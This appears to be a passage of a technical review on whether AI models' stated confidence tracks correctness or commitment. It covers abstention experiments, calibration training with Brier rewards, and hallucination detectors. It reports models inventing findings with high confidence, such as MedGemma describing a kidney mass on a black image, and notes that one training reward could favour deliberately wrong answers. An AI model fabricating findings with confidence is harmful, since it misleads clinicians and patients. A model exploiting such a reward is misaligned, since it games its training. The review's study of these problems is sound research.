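Four models answered without reasoning first. The questions were short factual ones from SimpleQA, with four options each, and science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with ten options. For comparison, Kumaran took the token probability of the chosen option and corrected its scale using separate questions. The main measure is the decision–truth gap:

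$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model gave to the user had higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it withheld. The second is the usual AUROC for right and wrong answers. A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model gives an answer than of whether the answer is right.

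| Model and questions | Answers withheld | Gap: labels | Gap: number | Gap: token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 68% | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 15% | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 72% | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 9% | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 83% | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 6% | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
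| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 73% | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 31% | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap for the labels was positive in all eight cases. Kumaran describes the gap for token probability as near zero or negative in seven of the eight, but two of the values, +0.14 and +0.10, are above his 0.05 minimum for a meaningful gap, so six is a fairer count.

The contrast between stated confidence and token probability comes almost entirely from how well each predicts correctness. Averaged over the eight cases, the confidence labels and token probability predicted abstention about equally well (AUROC 0.74 and 0.73), but token probability was much better at predicting correctness (0.71 against 0.59).

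The models' decisions to give or withhold an answer were only weakly related to correctness. GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, but also 65% of its right ones. Used as an error detector, the decision has an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 across the eight cases, so confidence that only followed the decision would do poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran also repeated the third step without the warning. GPT-4o then withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, although the answers and their stated confidence were the same. The gaps for the labels remained, with a median of +0.16. At most, then, stated confidence tracks which answers a model is more willing to give, but it doesn't determine how many the model will give, which depends heavily on the instructions.

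### Could a threshold explain the gap?

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness and doesn't measure commitment. Suppose a model produces 50 answers with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 with 80% confidence, of which 40 are right. It withholds every answer with confidence below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because many answers at 60% are right and some at 80% are wrong. The gap between the two AUROCs is +0.38.

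Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to rule out the rival account, in which stated confidence is a noisy estimate of truth and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold. He uses token probability $t$ as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer and fits a line to the stated confidence $c$:

$$c = \alpha + \beta t + \varepsilon$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is how far the stated confidence is above or below what token probability predicts. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of truth, the residual would be noise and predict nothing. For the labels, the residual predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). When he instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

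I don't think this rules out the rival account.

The model's estimate can be modeled as $c = z + e$, where $z$ is its evidence that the answer is right and $e$ is an error in weighing that evidence. The model states $c$ and abstains when $c$ is below a threshold. Removing $z$ leaves $e$, which is unrelated to correctness but affects whether $c$ falls below the threshold. The residual therefore predicts abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. His own account has the same form, with a commitment component in place of $e$.

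The residual would predict nothing only if the error arose as the model wrote its confidence and had no effect on the later decision. The data count against that possibility, but they can't distinguish readiness to commit from mistaken belief. Someone who misremembers a capital city will state high confidence and give the answer they remember, and the natural explanation is that they believe it.

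Kumaran puts particular weight on cases where the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that higher residual confidence went with more errors. Some of this is an artefact. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 in 98.6% of its usable replies. Subtracting a multiple of token probability from a near-constant produces a residual that ranks answers in the reverse order of token probability. Token probability had an AUROC of about 0.8 there, so reversing it gives about 0.2, close to the published residual figure of 0.215. The ten labels also produce many ties, so the same effect must be present there to some degree.

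A separate analysis avoids this problem by predicting correctness from all the signals together. Token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what they jointly explained, while the stated measures typically added about 2%. For these four models, stated confidence therefore provided little information about correctness beyond token probability. This matters for a deferral gate regardless of whether the rest of the stated confidence reflects commitment or mistaken belief.

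A more direct test would vary the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for confidence. As the penalty rises, stated confidence should stay the same if it measures correctness and fall if it measures readiness to commit. Models may be able to report the two separately, since those Asad and colleagues studied gave different ratings for belief and commitment when told to lie.

### Reasoning models

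Kumaran ran the same procedure on four models that reason in writing before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. He added hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and the text-only part of *Humanity's Last Exam*. The gap for the labels was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where its confidence barely varied.

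Stated confidence can still be useful when the gap is positive. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness, higher than in any of the tests without reasoning, and 0.96 for abstention. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the same model got 7% of the answers right and its AUROC for correctness was 0.59, but it still chose to give the user 54% of its answers.

The attempt to separate commitment from evidence is weaker here. Token probability was available in only seven of the 16 cases, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of those seven. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before writing it, so the probability of the answer token is a poor measure of doubts earlier in the reasoning. Kumaran therefore treats token probability as only a partial reference.

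The models' own reasoning was also in context both when they stated their confidence and when they decided whether to answer. Confident wording in that reasoning could lead them to state higher confidence and to answer more often. This explanation may not apply to VLMs, since Yang and colleagues found that VLMs' stated confidence changes little when their reasoning is replaced.

### Evidence from inside the model

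For Gemma 4, Kumaran also recorded the internal activations just after the answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. A simple classifier trained on them predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had processed the options or an answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared after the question. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

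The decision was unsurprisingly easier to predict, because the model computes it from its own activations, whereas correctness also depends on facts that the model may never have learned. Kumaran also found that the direction in the activations that best predicted the decision was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted correctness. But Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones on these questions, so the decision and correctness were nearly unrelated to begin with.

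The strongest internal evidence comes from an intervention by Kumaran, who took the difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, removed the part shared with token probability, and added the rest to Gemma 4's activations as it decided whether to answer. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. So something specific to stated confidence can influence whether the model answers.

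The corresponding direction for token probability also changed how often the model abstained. This agrees with an earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). In that study, both signals helped predict abstention in all four models tested. The intervention doesn't show whether the shared state is a readiness to commit to an answer or a belief, possibly mistaken, that the answer is right.

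### What this would explain about fabrication

If stated confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer, a model that invents a syndrome and is ready to present it as fact would report high confidence for the same reason that it answers. This would fit both the high confidence Mason reported for plausible inventions and MedGemma's high confidence on blank mammograms.

Kumaran's experiments used only text, so extending the idea to images is a hypothesis. They also tested ordinary mistakes more than fabrication, such as describing a scan that doesn't exist. The multiple-choice questions included a correct option, and 76% to 84% of the wrong answers on SimpleQA were the option closest in meaning to the right one.

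Some results on images are compatible with the hypothesis. Using POPE, a test of whether models can tell if an object is in a photograph, Zhang compared six VLMs' stated confidence with how much their answer probabilities changed when the relevant part of the image was blurred. The correlations ranged from −0.083 to 0.051, so stated confidence was almost unrelated to this measure of whether the model had used the image, though that doesn't show what it was related to.

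The hypothesis also implies that stated confidence will be most useful where a model is good at deciding when to abstain. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that telling VLMs to abstain when unsure made them nearly perfectly robust in several tests on everyday images. The instruction didn't work for specialised tasks such as classifying galaxies by shape, a failure they attribute to the models' lack of specialist knowledge. Medical scans may well be more like these specialised images than everyday ones.

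Applying Kumaran's three steps to a mix of real and blank scans could directly test whether commitment drives stated confidence. If it does, a model should state high confidence in the invented reports it would later send to a doctor, and lower confidence in those it would withhold.

### Confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that calibration suits measurement-like signals such as token probability, but that applying it to a sentence like "I'm 95% sure", as researchers do, is a category error. The paper treats such a sentence as testimony and compares the model to an eyewitness, whose statement has value only if it is based on what the witness saw.

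The paper proposes three norms for trusting such a witness:

- **Sensitivity to defeaters.** A defeater is a philosopher's term for information that undermines the grounds for a belief. Learning that a room has red lighting, for example, undermines the belief that its walls are red. Confidence should respond to such information.
- **A link between reasons and confidence.** A witness who mentions that a number plate was half hidden should be less sure of the number.
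- **Coherence across modalities.** Roughly, what the model writes should fit what the image shows.

To illustrate the argument, the paper tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items, using added noise, hidden image areas, challenges in text, and pressure given without reasons. The model gave specific visual reasons, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum under mild degradation, even as the evidence it cited got weaker. The paper concludes that the model is not yet a trustworthy witness, and that aggregate calibration would reveal its overconfidence but miss this mismatch between confidence and cited evidence.

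The best reply in defense of calibration is that confidence should fall only if accuracy does. If a model still classifies mildly noisy images correctly, near-maximum confidence is justified, and lowering it to match the noise would make it less well calibrated. By this standard, Qwen2-VL's nearly constant confidence was reasonable for most of Ferdous's food photographs. If accuracy does fall, researchers can detect the problem by computing calibration separately for each level of damage, as Ferdous did. The failure would then come from averaging over unlike cases, and fixing it wouldn't require a new concept of confidence.

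Calibration also doesn't assume that stated confidence reports an internal measurement. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes stated confidence as text generated by a model that has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. The paper also notes that calibration can come from outside the model, for example by temperature scaling on cases with known answers. A weather forecast is also a statement, and people can check it by recording how often it rains when the forecaster says 70%. A hospital needs the same kind of record to use stated confidence as a gate. Persuasive reasons can't replace that record because they also make wrong answers more convincing.

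The testimony view has one practical advantage, which is that some of its tests, unlike calibration, don't require known answers. If someone covers the part of a scan that a model cited as its evidence and the model's confidence doesn't change, that is a warning sign even when nobody knows the diagnosis. A drop in confidence is less informative, because a model could lower its confidence whenever an image looks damaged and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

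Kumaran's claim is about what a model's stated confidence tracks, while the position paper's is about how to judge that confidence. The two are easy to confuse because a witness also commits to what they say. If Kumaran is right, models resemble witnesses who are surest of whatever they have decided to say, which is a reason to trust their testimony less.

### How often current models guess

Models differ widely in how often they answer a question rather than decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, whose current version has 3,000 open-answer factual questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. The rate counts honest mistakes as well as fabrications, so "guessing rate"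 would be a better name.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest guessing rates, at 4% and 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it did not get right, which implies a guessing rate of about 69%. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1's accuracy was about nine points higher than Carbon's, but its guessing rate was about six times as high.

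The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the version of the test then in use, while accuracy rose by four points.

These tests didn't measure stated confidence, so they can't show whether models that guess more also state higher confidence. But if stated confidence follows commitment, 90% may mean something quite different from a model that almost always answers than from one that often declines, and a hospital that switches models would have to choose its threshold again. The figures also suggest that abstention can track correctness better than it did in Kumaran's tests. GPT-6 Astra declined far more often than its predecessor without losing accuracy, so most of its additional refusals were probably on questions it would have got wrong. If confidence followed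 commitment in a model like that, it would be a better guide to errors than GPT-4o's confidence was.

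## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Models guess partly because their training rewards it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and developers adjust it towards those that earn a higher reward. For reasoning models, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while declining earns nothing, and stating low confidence doesn't change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on stated confidence as well as correctness.

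### Using the Brier score as a reward

In their method, the model writes an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and earns

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ with probability $p$ and $c^2$ otherwise, so its expected value is

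$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the squared term is zero only when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second property depends on the reward for correctness. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that adding a reward of 1 for a right answer prevents this when the penalty is the Brier score. No finite reward is enough with a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit for confident errors.

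### When the average is the best answer

A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has to treat them all alike. If its answers have chances $p_i$ of being right, with an average of $\bar p$, and it states the same $c$ for all of them, its average penalty is

$$(c-\bar p)^2 + \bar p(1-\bar p).$$

A model that states the same confidence $c$ for every answer does best with $c = \bar p$, its average accuracy. A model that can tell its answers apart and states each answer's chance of being correct, $p_i$, has an average penalty of $\bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p_i)$, so telling answers apart reduces the penalty further by the variance of those chances.

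A model with 60% accuracy might have a 90% chance of being right on half of its answers and a 30% chance on the other half. If it always states 95%, its average penalty is about 0.36. Always stating 60% cuts the penalty to 0.24 and brings ECE to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.5. Stating 90% on the first half and 30% on the second cuts the penalty to 0.15 and raises AUROC to 0.81. A model that learns only its average accuracy can therefore achieve more than half of the total reduction in penalty.

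Damani and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
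| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the Brier reward greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. After training for correctness only, the model had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, which is what a model gets by always stating 100% confidence. With the Brier reward, it scored 0.21. Most of that improvement didn't require telling correct answers from wrong ones, since always stating 62% would have given it 0.235. But the model did learn to tell them apart to some extent (AUROC 0.69), and this carried over to unfamiliar questions.

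The model was also still overconfident on some of those unfamiliar questions. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, adapted this approach to VLMs. A VLM can misread a diagram and then reason correctly from the misreading, and a single confidence score doesn't show which step went wrong. They therefore had the model describe the image, reason about it, and state a visual confidence $v$ and a reasoning confidence $r$, each from 0 to 10. After rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, they combined them with the harmonic mean:

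$$c = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. With a visual confidence of 0.1 and a reasoning confidence of 1, it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

The combined confidence can be trained with the Brier score, because the right answers are known. The visual confidence is harder to train, since nobody has labelled which descriptions are correct. Xiao and colleagues estimated this from the model's own token probabilities:

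1. The model writes a description of the original image.
2. They hide a random 80% of the image and compute the probabilities the model would now give to the next token at each point in the same description.
3. They measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$. A large difference means that the description depends on the image.
4. They also measure how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens when it saw the original image. This is the entropy $H$, and a low value means the model had few competing alternatives.

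The visual certainty signal, $S = \log D - \log H$, is high when a description depends on the image (high $D$) and the model had little doubt about its wording (low $H$). Gemini 3 Pro judged whether 1,500 image descriptions were correct, and the signal separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. In Zhang's tests of VLMs not trained to state calibrated confidence, stated confidence was almost unrelated to how much an answer depended on the image, so this method tries to link the two.

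During training, the method rescales $S$ relative to the other responses in the same batch and uses the result as the target for visual confidence. The target is therefore a ranking, and its average is about one half whether most descriptions in the batch are right or wrong. The method compares only the combined confidence with correctness. It also penalises weakly grounded words in a description more heavily when the response earns a low reward.

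They trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly of mathematics with diagrams.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| 4B, single confidence with Brier reward | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
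| 8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

For the 4B model, Damani and colleagues' simpler reward produced most of the improvement. Splitting the confidence in two without the visual signal brought no further improvement (ECE 0.164, AUROC 0.682), but adding the signal raised AUROC to 0.751. Much of the fall in ECE also came from better answers, since a 21-point gain in accuracy closes a large part of the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same.

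The figures reported for the 8B model before the training look wrong. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, but the reported ECE is 0.401 and the error rate is 0.390. On a set of geometry problems, the table gives an ECE of 0.734 with an error rate of 0.486. The paper's text gives the model's average ECE as 0.204, not 0.401. When Yang and colleagues tested the untrained 8B model themselves on ten of the benchmarks, it had an ECE of 0.275 and an AUROC of 0.664. On the same ten, the trained model's published figures average 0.081 and 0.768. The training still helped, but the gain in AUROC is about half the gain calculated from the original figures.

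VL-Calibration's reward can also favor deliberately wrong answers, an incentive that Damani and colleagues had ruled out. It weights the calibration penalty twice as heavily as correctness, so an answer with calibrated confidence $p$ earns on average $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$ before the visual term. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model could gain by giving up on hard questions. The large rise in accuracy suggests that it rarely did so, but anyone who raises the calibration weight further should watch for this.

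### A medical method

In June 2026, Senoglu and colleagues published a training method for medical image questions. They gave the model each training question in four versions, using either the real image or a black one, and either the original answer options or a shuffled set with new wrong options. For each version, they sampled ten answers and used the share that were correct as the target for the model's confidence.

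The training objective has four parts. A Brier term pulls confidence towards the target, and an anchor term pulls it towards 50% so that it doesn't collapse to an extreme. An alignment term compares versions of the same question. For example, if replacing the image with a black one lowers the model's accuracy by 40 points, its confidence should also fall by 40 points. The last term keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model.

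MedGemma 4B was trained on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA, then tested on new questions from the same collection and on two other benchmarks, PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA. The accuracies in the table were measured after training.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE: before | After | AUROC: before | After | Brier: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
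| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.445 | 0.243 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.617 | 0.257 |

On OmniMedVQA, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better after training, although ECE got worse. Mean confidence fell from 83% to 72% on right answers and from 76% to 32% on wrong ones. The trained model was underconfident overall. The anchor helps explain this, because it had four times the weight of the Brier term. If these were the only two terms, the best confidence for an answer with probability $p$ of being right would be $0.4 + 0.2p$, so even an answer certain to be right would get only 60%.

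On the other two benchmarks, the model learned much less than the ECE figures suggest. Always stating 50% confidence gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The trained model scored 0.243 on PMC-VQA, barely better, and 0.257 on MedXpertQA, slightly worse. On PMC-VQA, always stating 50% would also have given an ECE of 0.037, well below the trained model's 0.097.

Senoglu and colleagues also considered a system that abstains unless its confidence reaches 6 out of 10. For every 100 OmniMedVQA cases, the trained MedGemma would give about 74 recommendations, of which 71 would be right. On MedXpertQA, it would give 25 wrong recommendations per 100 cases, compared with 76 for the untrained model, which recommended something in nearly every case. But the trained model's AUROC there was 0.514, meaning its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the 25 wrong recommendations would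 probably come with only about eight right ones. The model had learned to be less confident about difficult questions as a group, which would prevent harm by reducing how many recommendations it made, right or wrong.

A system could also flag low-confidence cases for review. With a confidence threshold of 3 out of 10 on OmniMedVQA, the trained model would flag 10.6% of cases, and 91.5% of those would be errors. This would catch about half of all errors, whereas using the untrained model's confidence would catch almost none. Before relying on this, a hospital would need evidence that its own cases resemble the training data.

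### Emotions, objects and noisy pairs

In *EmoCaliber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to identify the emotion an image evokes. People often disagree about this, so low confidence can reflect real ambiguity as well as a weakness of the model. The model first learned to reason in a fixed order, then to state its confidence. The confidence labels used in training depended on the model's token probabilities and, for wrong answers, on how far the chosen emotion was from the right one. For example, mistaking amusement for contentment received a higher confidence label than mistaking it for anger. A final stage used reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward.

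On emotion categories from the training collections, EmoCaliber had an ECE of 0.136, compared with 0.492 for the original model and 0.282 for GPT-5. Its AUROC was 0.709, well above the original model's 0.562 but about the same as GPT-5's 0.694. On the simpler question of whether an image is positive or negative, GPT-5 separated right and wrong answers better than EmoCaliber did (0.743 against 0.661). Reinforcement learning added little, lowering ECE on the emotion categories from 0.147 to 0.136.

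Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, dealt more directly with invented objects. They located the object each question asked about, added noise to that part of the image, and trained the model to state a confidence that fell from 100% for an untouched object to 0% at maximum noise. A second training stage taught the model to prefer the assigned confidence $c$ to its opposite, $100\% - c$. They report that calibration improved on POPE and on AMBER, which covers more types of hallucination, without a loss of accuracy.

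The labels are a weak point of this method because they measure noise instead of accuracy. A steak in a moderately noisy image may still be easy to recognise, and then a confidence of 50% is too low. Senoglu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often the model was right in each condition.

Yang and colleagues also describe *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that VLMs' confidence was insensitive to degraded images. To correct this, Du's team used reinforcement learning on pairs of original and noisy images.

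### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues challenged the idea that calibration training makes a model assess its own work. They compared Qwen3-VL with the versions trained with VL-Calibration and ran three tests of whether a model's stated confidence responds to what it has written.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and kept everything else the same. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, and counted a divergence of up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. The table shows how often the probabilities were nearly unchanged, with ranges across four mathematical benchmarks.

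| Replaced part | 4B, before | 4B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

These figures exaggerate the problem in two ways. First, the prompt for the new descriptions asked for different wording that was still true to the image and led to the same answer. If both descriptions are accurate, confidence should stay the same. Second, the trained model states two scores, and the researchers averaged their divergences. If a new description gives a divergence of 0.2 for visual confidence and none for reasoning confidence, the average is 0.1, which counts as nearly unchanged. The untrained model states only one score, so averaging doesn't reduce its divergence.

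The increase was also much smaller for the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79% for the image description. According to the paper's appendix, other training methods, including Damani and colleagues' reward, made confidence somewhat more responsive. The results for replaced answers are harder to dismiss, since a different answer to the same question should usually change the chance of being right. But VL-Calibration's two scores are meant to rate the description and the reasoning, not the answer itself.

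The second test hid the written reasoning, and confidence rose again once all of it was hidden. The trained model's confidence changed less than the untrained model's.

For the third test, the researchers looked for phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in the reasoning. They found at least one in 22.5% of the untrained 4B model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. They cut the reasoning off just before each phrase and again after the sentence containing it, and both times measured confidence in the original final answer. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained one, so the trained model was more responsive on this test. Confidence did not generally fall, but a fall isn't always appropriate, because a model that writes "wait" may be about to correct a mistake.

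### Two scores for grounding

Yang and colleagues turned the first two tests into scores. Let $\mu$ be the model's expected confidence, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities and scaled to between 0 and 1. The first score compares confidence with the model's own reasoning visible and hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\text{reasoning visible}) - \mu(\text{reasoning hidden})\bigr]$$

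The second compares a good version of a response with one that contains a single error:

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\text{good version}) - \mu(\text{bad version})\bigr]$$

TGS stands for trajectory-grounding score, where the trajectory is everything the model writes before its confidence. For TGS-pair, a larger model that was shown the correct answer wrote the good versions. Each bad version had a false visual detail, a mistake in the reasoning or a wrong answer, and the final score is the average over these three kinds. Both scores can range from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks. The ECE and AUROC values come from Xiao and colleagues' evaluation.

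| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, trained | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, before | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, trained | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

ECE and AUROC improved a lot, but neither grounding score did. The trained models' slightly negative TGS-self means that hiding their reasoning raised their confidence a little. The 4B model's TGS-self is compatible with zero (95% interval −0.037 to 0.013), and its TGS-pair fell too little to mean much. The safest reading is that training improved the confidence scores without making them depend more on the written reasoning.

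Full masking also creates an unnatural input, since a model otherwise never has to state its confidence without access to its reasoning. The image, question and answer remain visible and may be enough for a good estimate. Damani and colleagues found something similar in text. Their trained model normally writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and omitting that analysis raised its Brier score on HotpotQA only from 0.21 to 0.23.

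A confidence score can therefore be useful even if it does not depend on the model's reasoning. A model may learn which images and questions it tends to get wrong, and scores with an AUROC of 0.76 would help a deferral gate however the model arrives at them. But suppose a model describes the same X-ray twice, once correctly and once with an invented fracture. A confidence score based only on the X-ray and the question would be the same both times, so it could not show which description was fabricated.

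How well such a score transfers to new material matters more. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on samples from GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, and MM-Vet, a mixed set of visual tasks. Training slightly lowered AUROC on GQA, from 0.624 to 0.614 for the 4B model and from 0.610 to 0.600 for the 8B model, and barely changed it on MM-Vet. The 4B model's ECE got worse on both. Xiao and colleagues, however, found better separation on A-OKVQA, which combines photographs with general knowledge, so transfer doesn't always fail. All of these models have 4 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer better or check their own reasoning more closely.

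### False details and missing images

Some of these experiments tested trained models on fabricated content. In TGS-pair, for example, a false visual detail such as a wrong colour, count or object was inserted into an otherwise accurate description. The models' confidence responded less to these details than to wrong answers. Some of the details may have been hard to spot, since another 8B model that compared both descriptions with the image identified the altered one only 75.5% of the time. Still, a model that doesn't notice a false detail inserted into its description may not notice one it invented itself.

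Xiao and colleagues removed the images from questions in DynaMath, a set of mathematical problems with figures, and compared mean confidence with and without the images.

| 4B model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| Single confidence with Brier reward | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This is the most encouraging result for stated confidence as a safety signal. The trained model's mean confidence without images was 0.218, so at most 27% of those answers can have had a confidence of 0.8 or more, though the averages don't show how many did. The training also compared each original image with a version that was 80% hidden, which may have prepared the model unusually well for a missing image. A plausible but unrelated image would be a harder test, as it was for the models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline.

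The trained model still invents details when the image is present. Xiao and colleagues reviewed its wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.40 and found that the most common cause was visual hallucination, meaning details that were absent from the image or misread.

For medical images, Senoglu and colleagues came close to testing this. Their models wrote fluent findings for black images, including a "solid, homogenous mass" that MedGemma diagnosed as kidney cancer. But they trained the models' stated confidence to match how often the chosen option was right, which can be well above zero when the wording of the question gives the answer away. A model could meet this target by stating 40% confidence in a diagnosis while describing a mass that isn't in the image. The study doesn't report the trained models' confidence on black images, so it is unclear whether this training would have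 lowered the confidence of 95 out of 100 that MedGemma stated for blank mammograms.

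## Other signals of fabrication

A hospital that can't retrain its model could look for invented findings using a signal other than stated confidence. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 scores, including stated confidence, on the same outputs. All its datasets are text-only.

They ran four open Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. They dropped the abstentions. "Hallucination" here covers any wrong answer, including a wrong choice in a multiple-choice test. In a second call, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

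Stated confidence ranked 11th of 17 by average AUROC for Qwen3-14B, 12th for Llama-3.1-8B, 13th for Qwen3-8B and 16th for Llama-3.2-3B. The table compares it with three other signals, averaged over the four models. Agreement checks for contradictions between the answer and five further samples. Perplexity is a score based on token probability. MIND is a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations.

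| Setting | Stated confidence | Agreement | Perplexity | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
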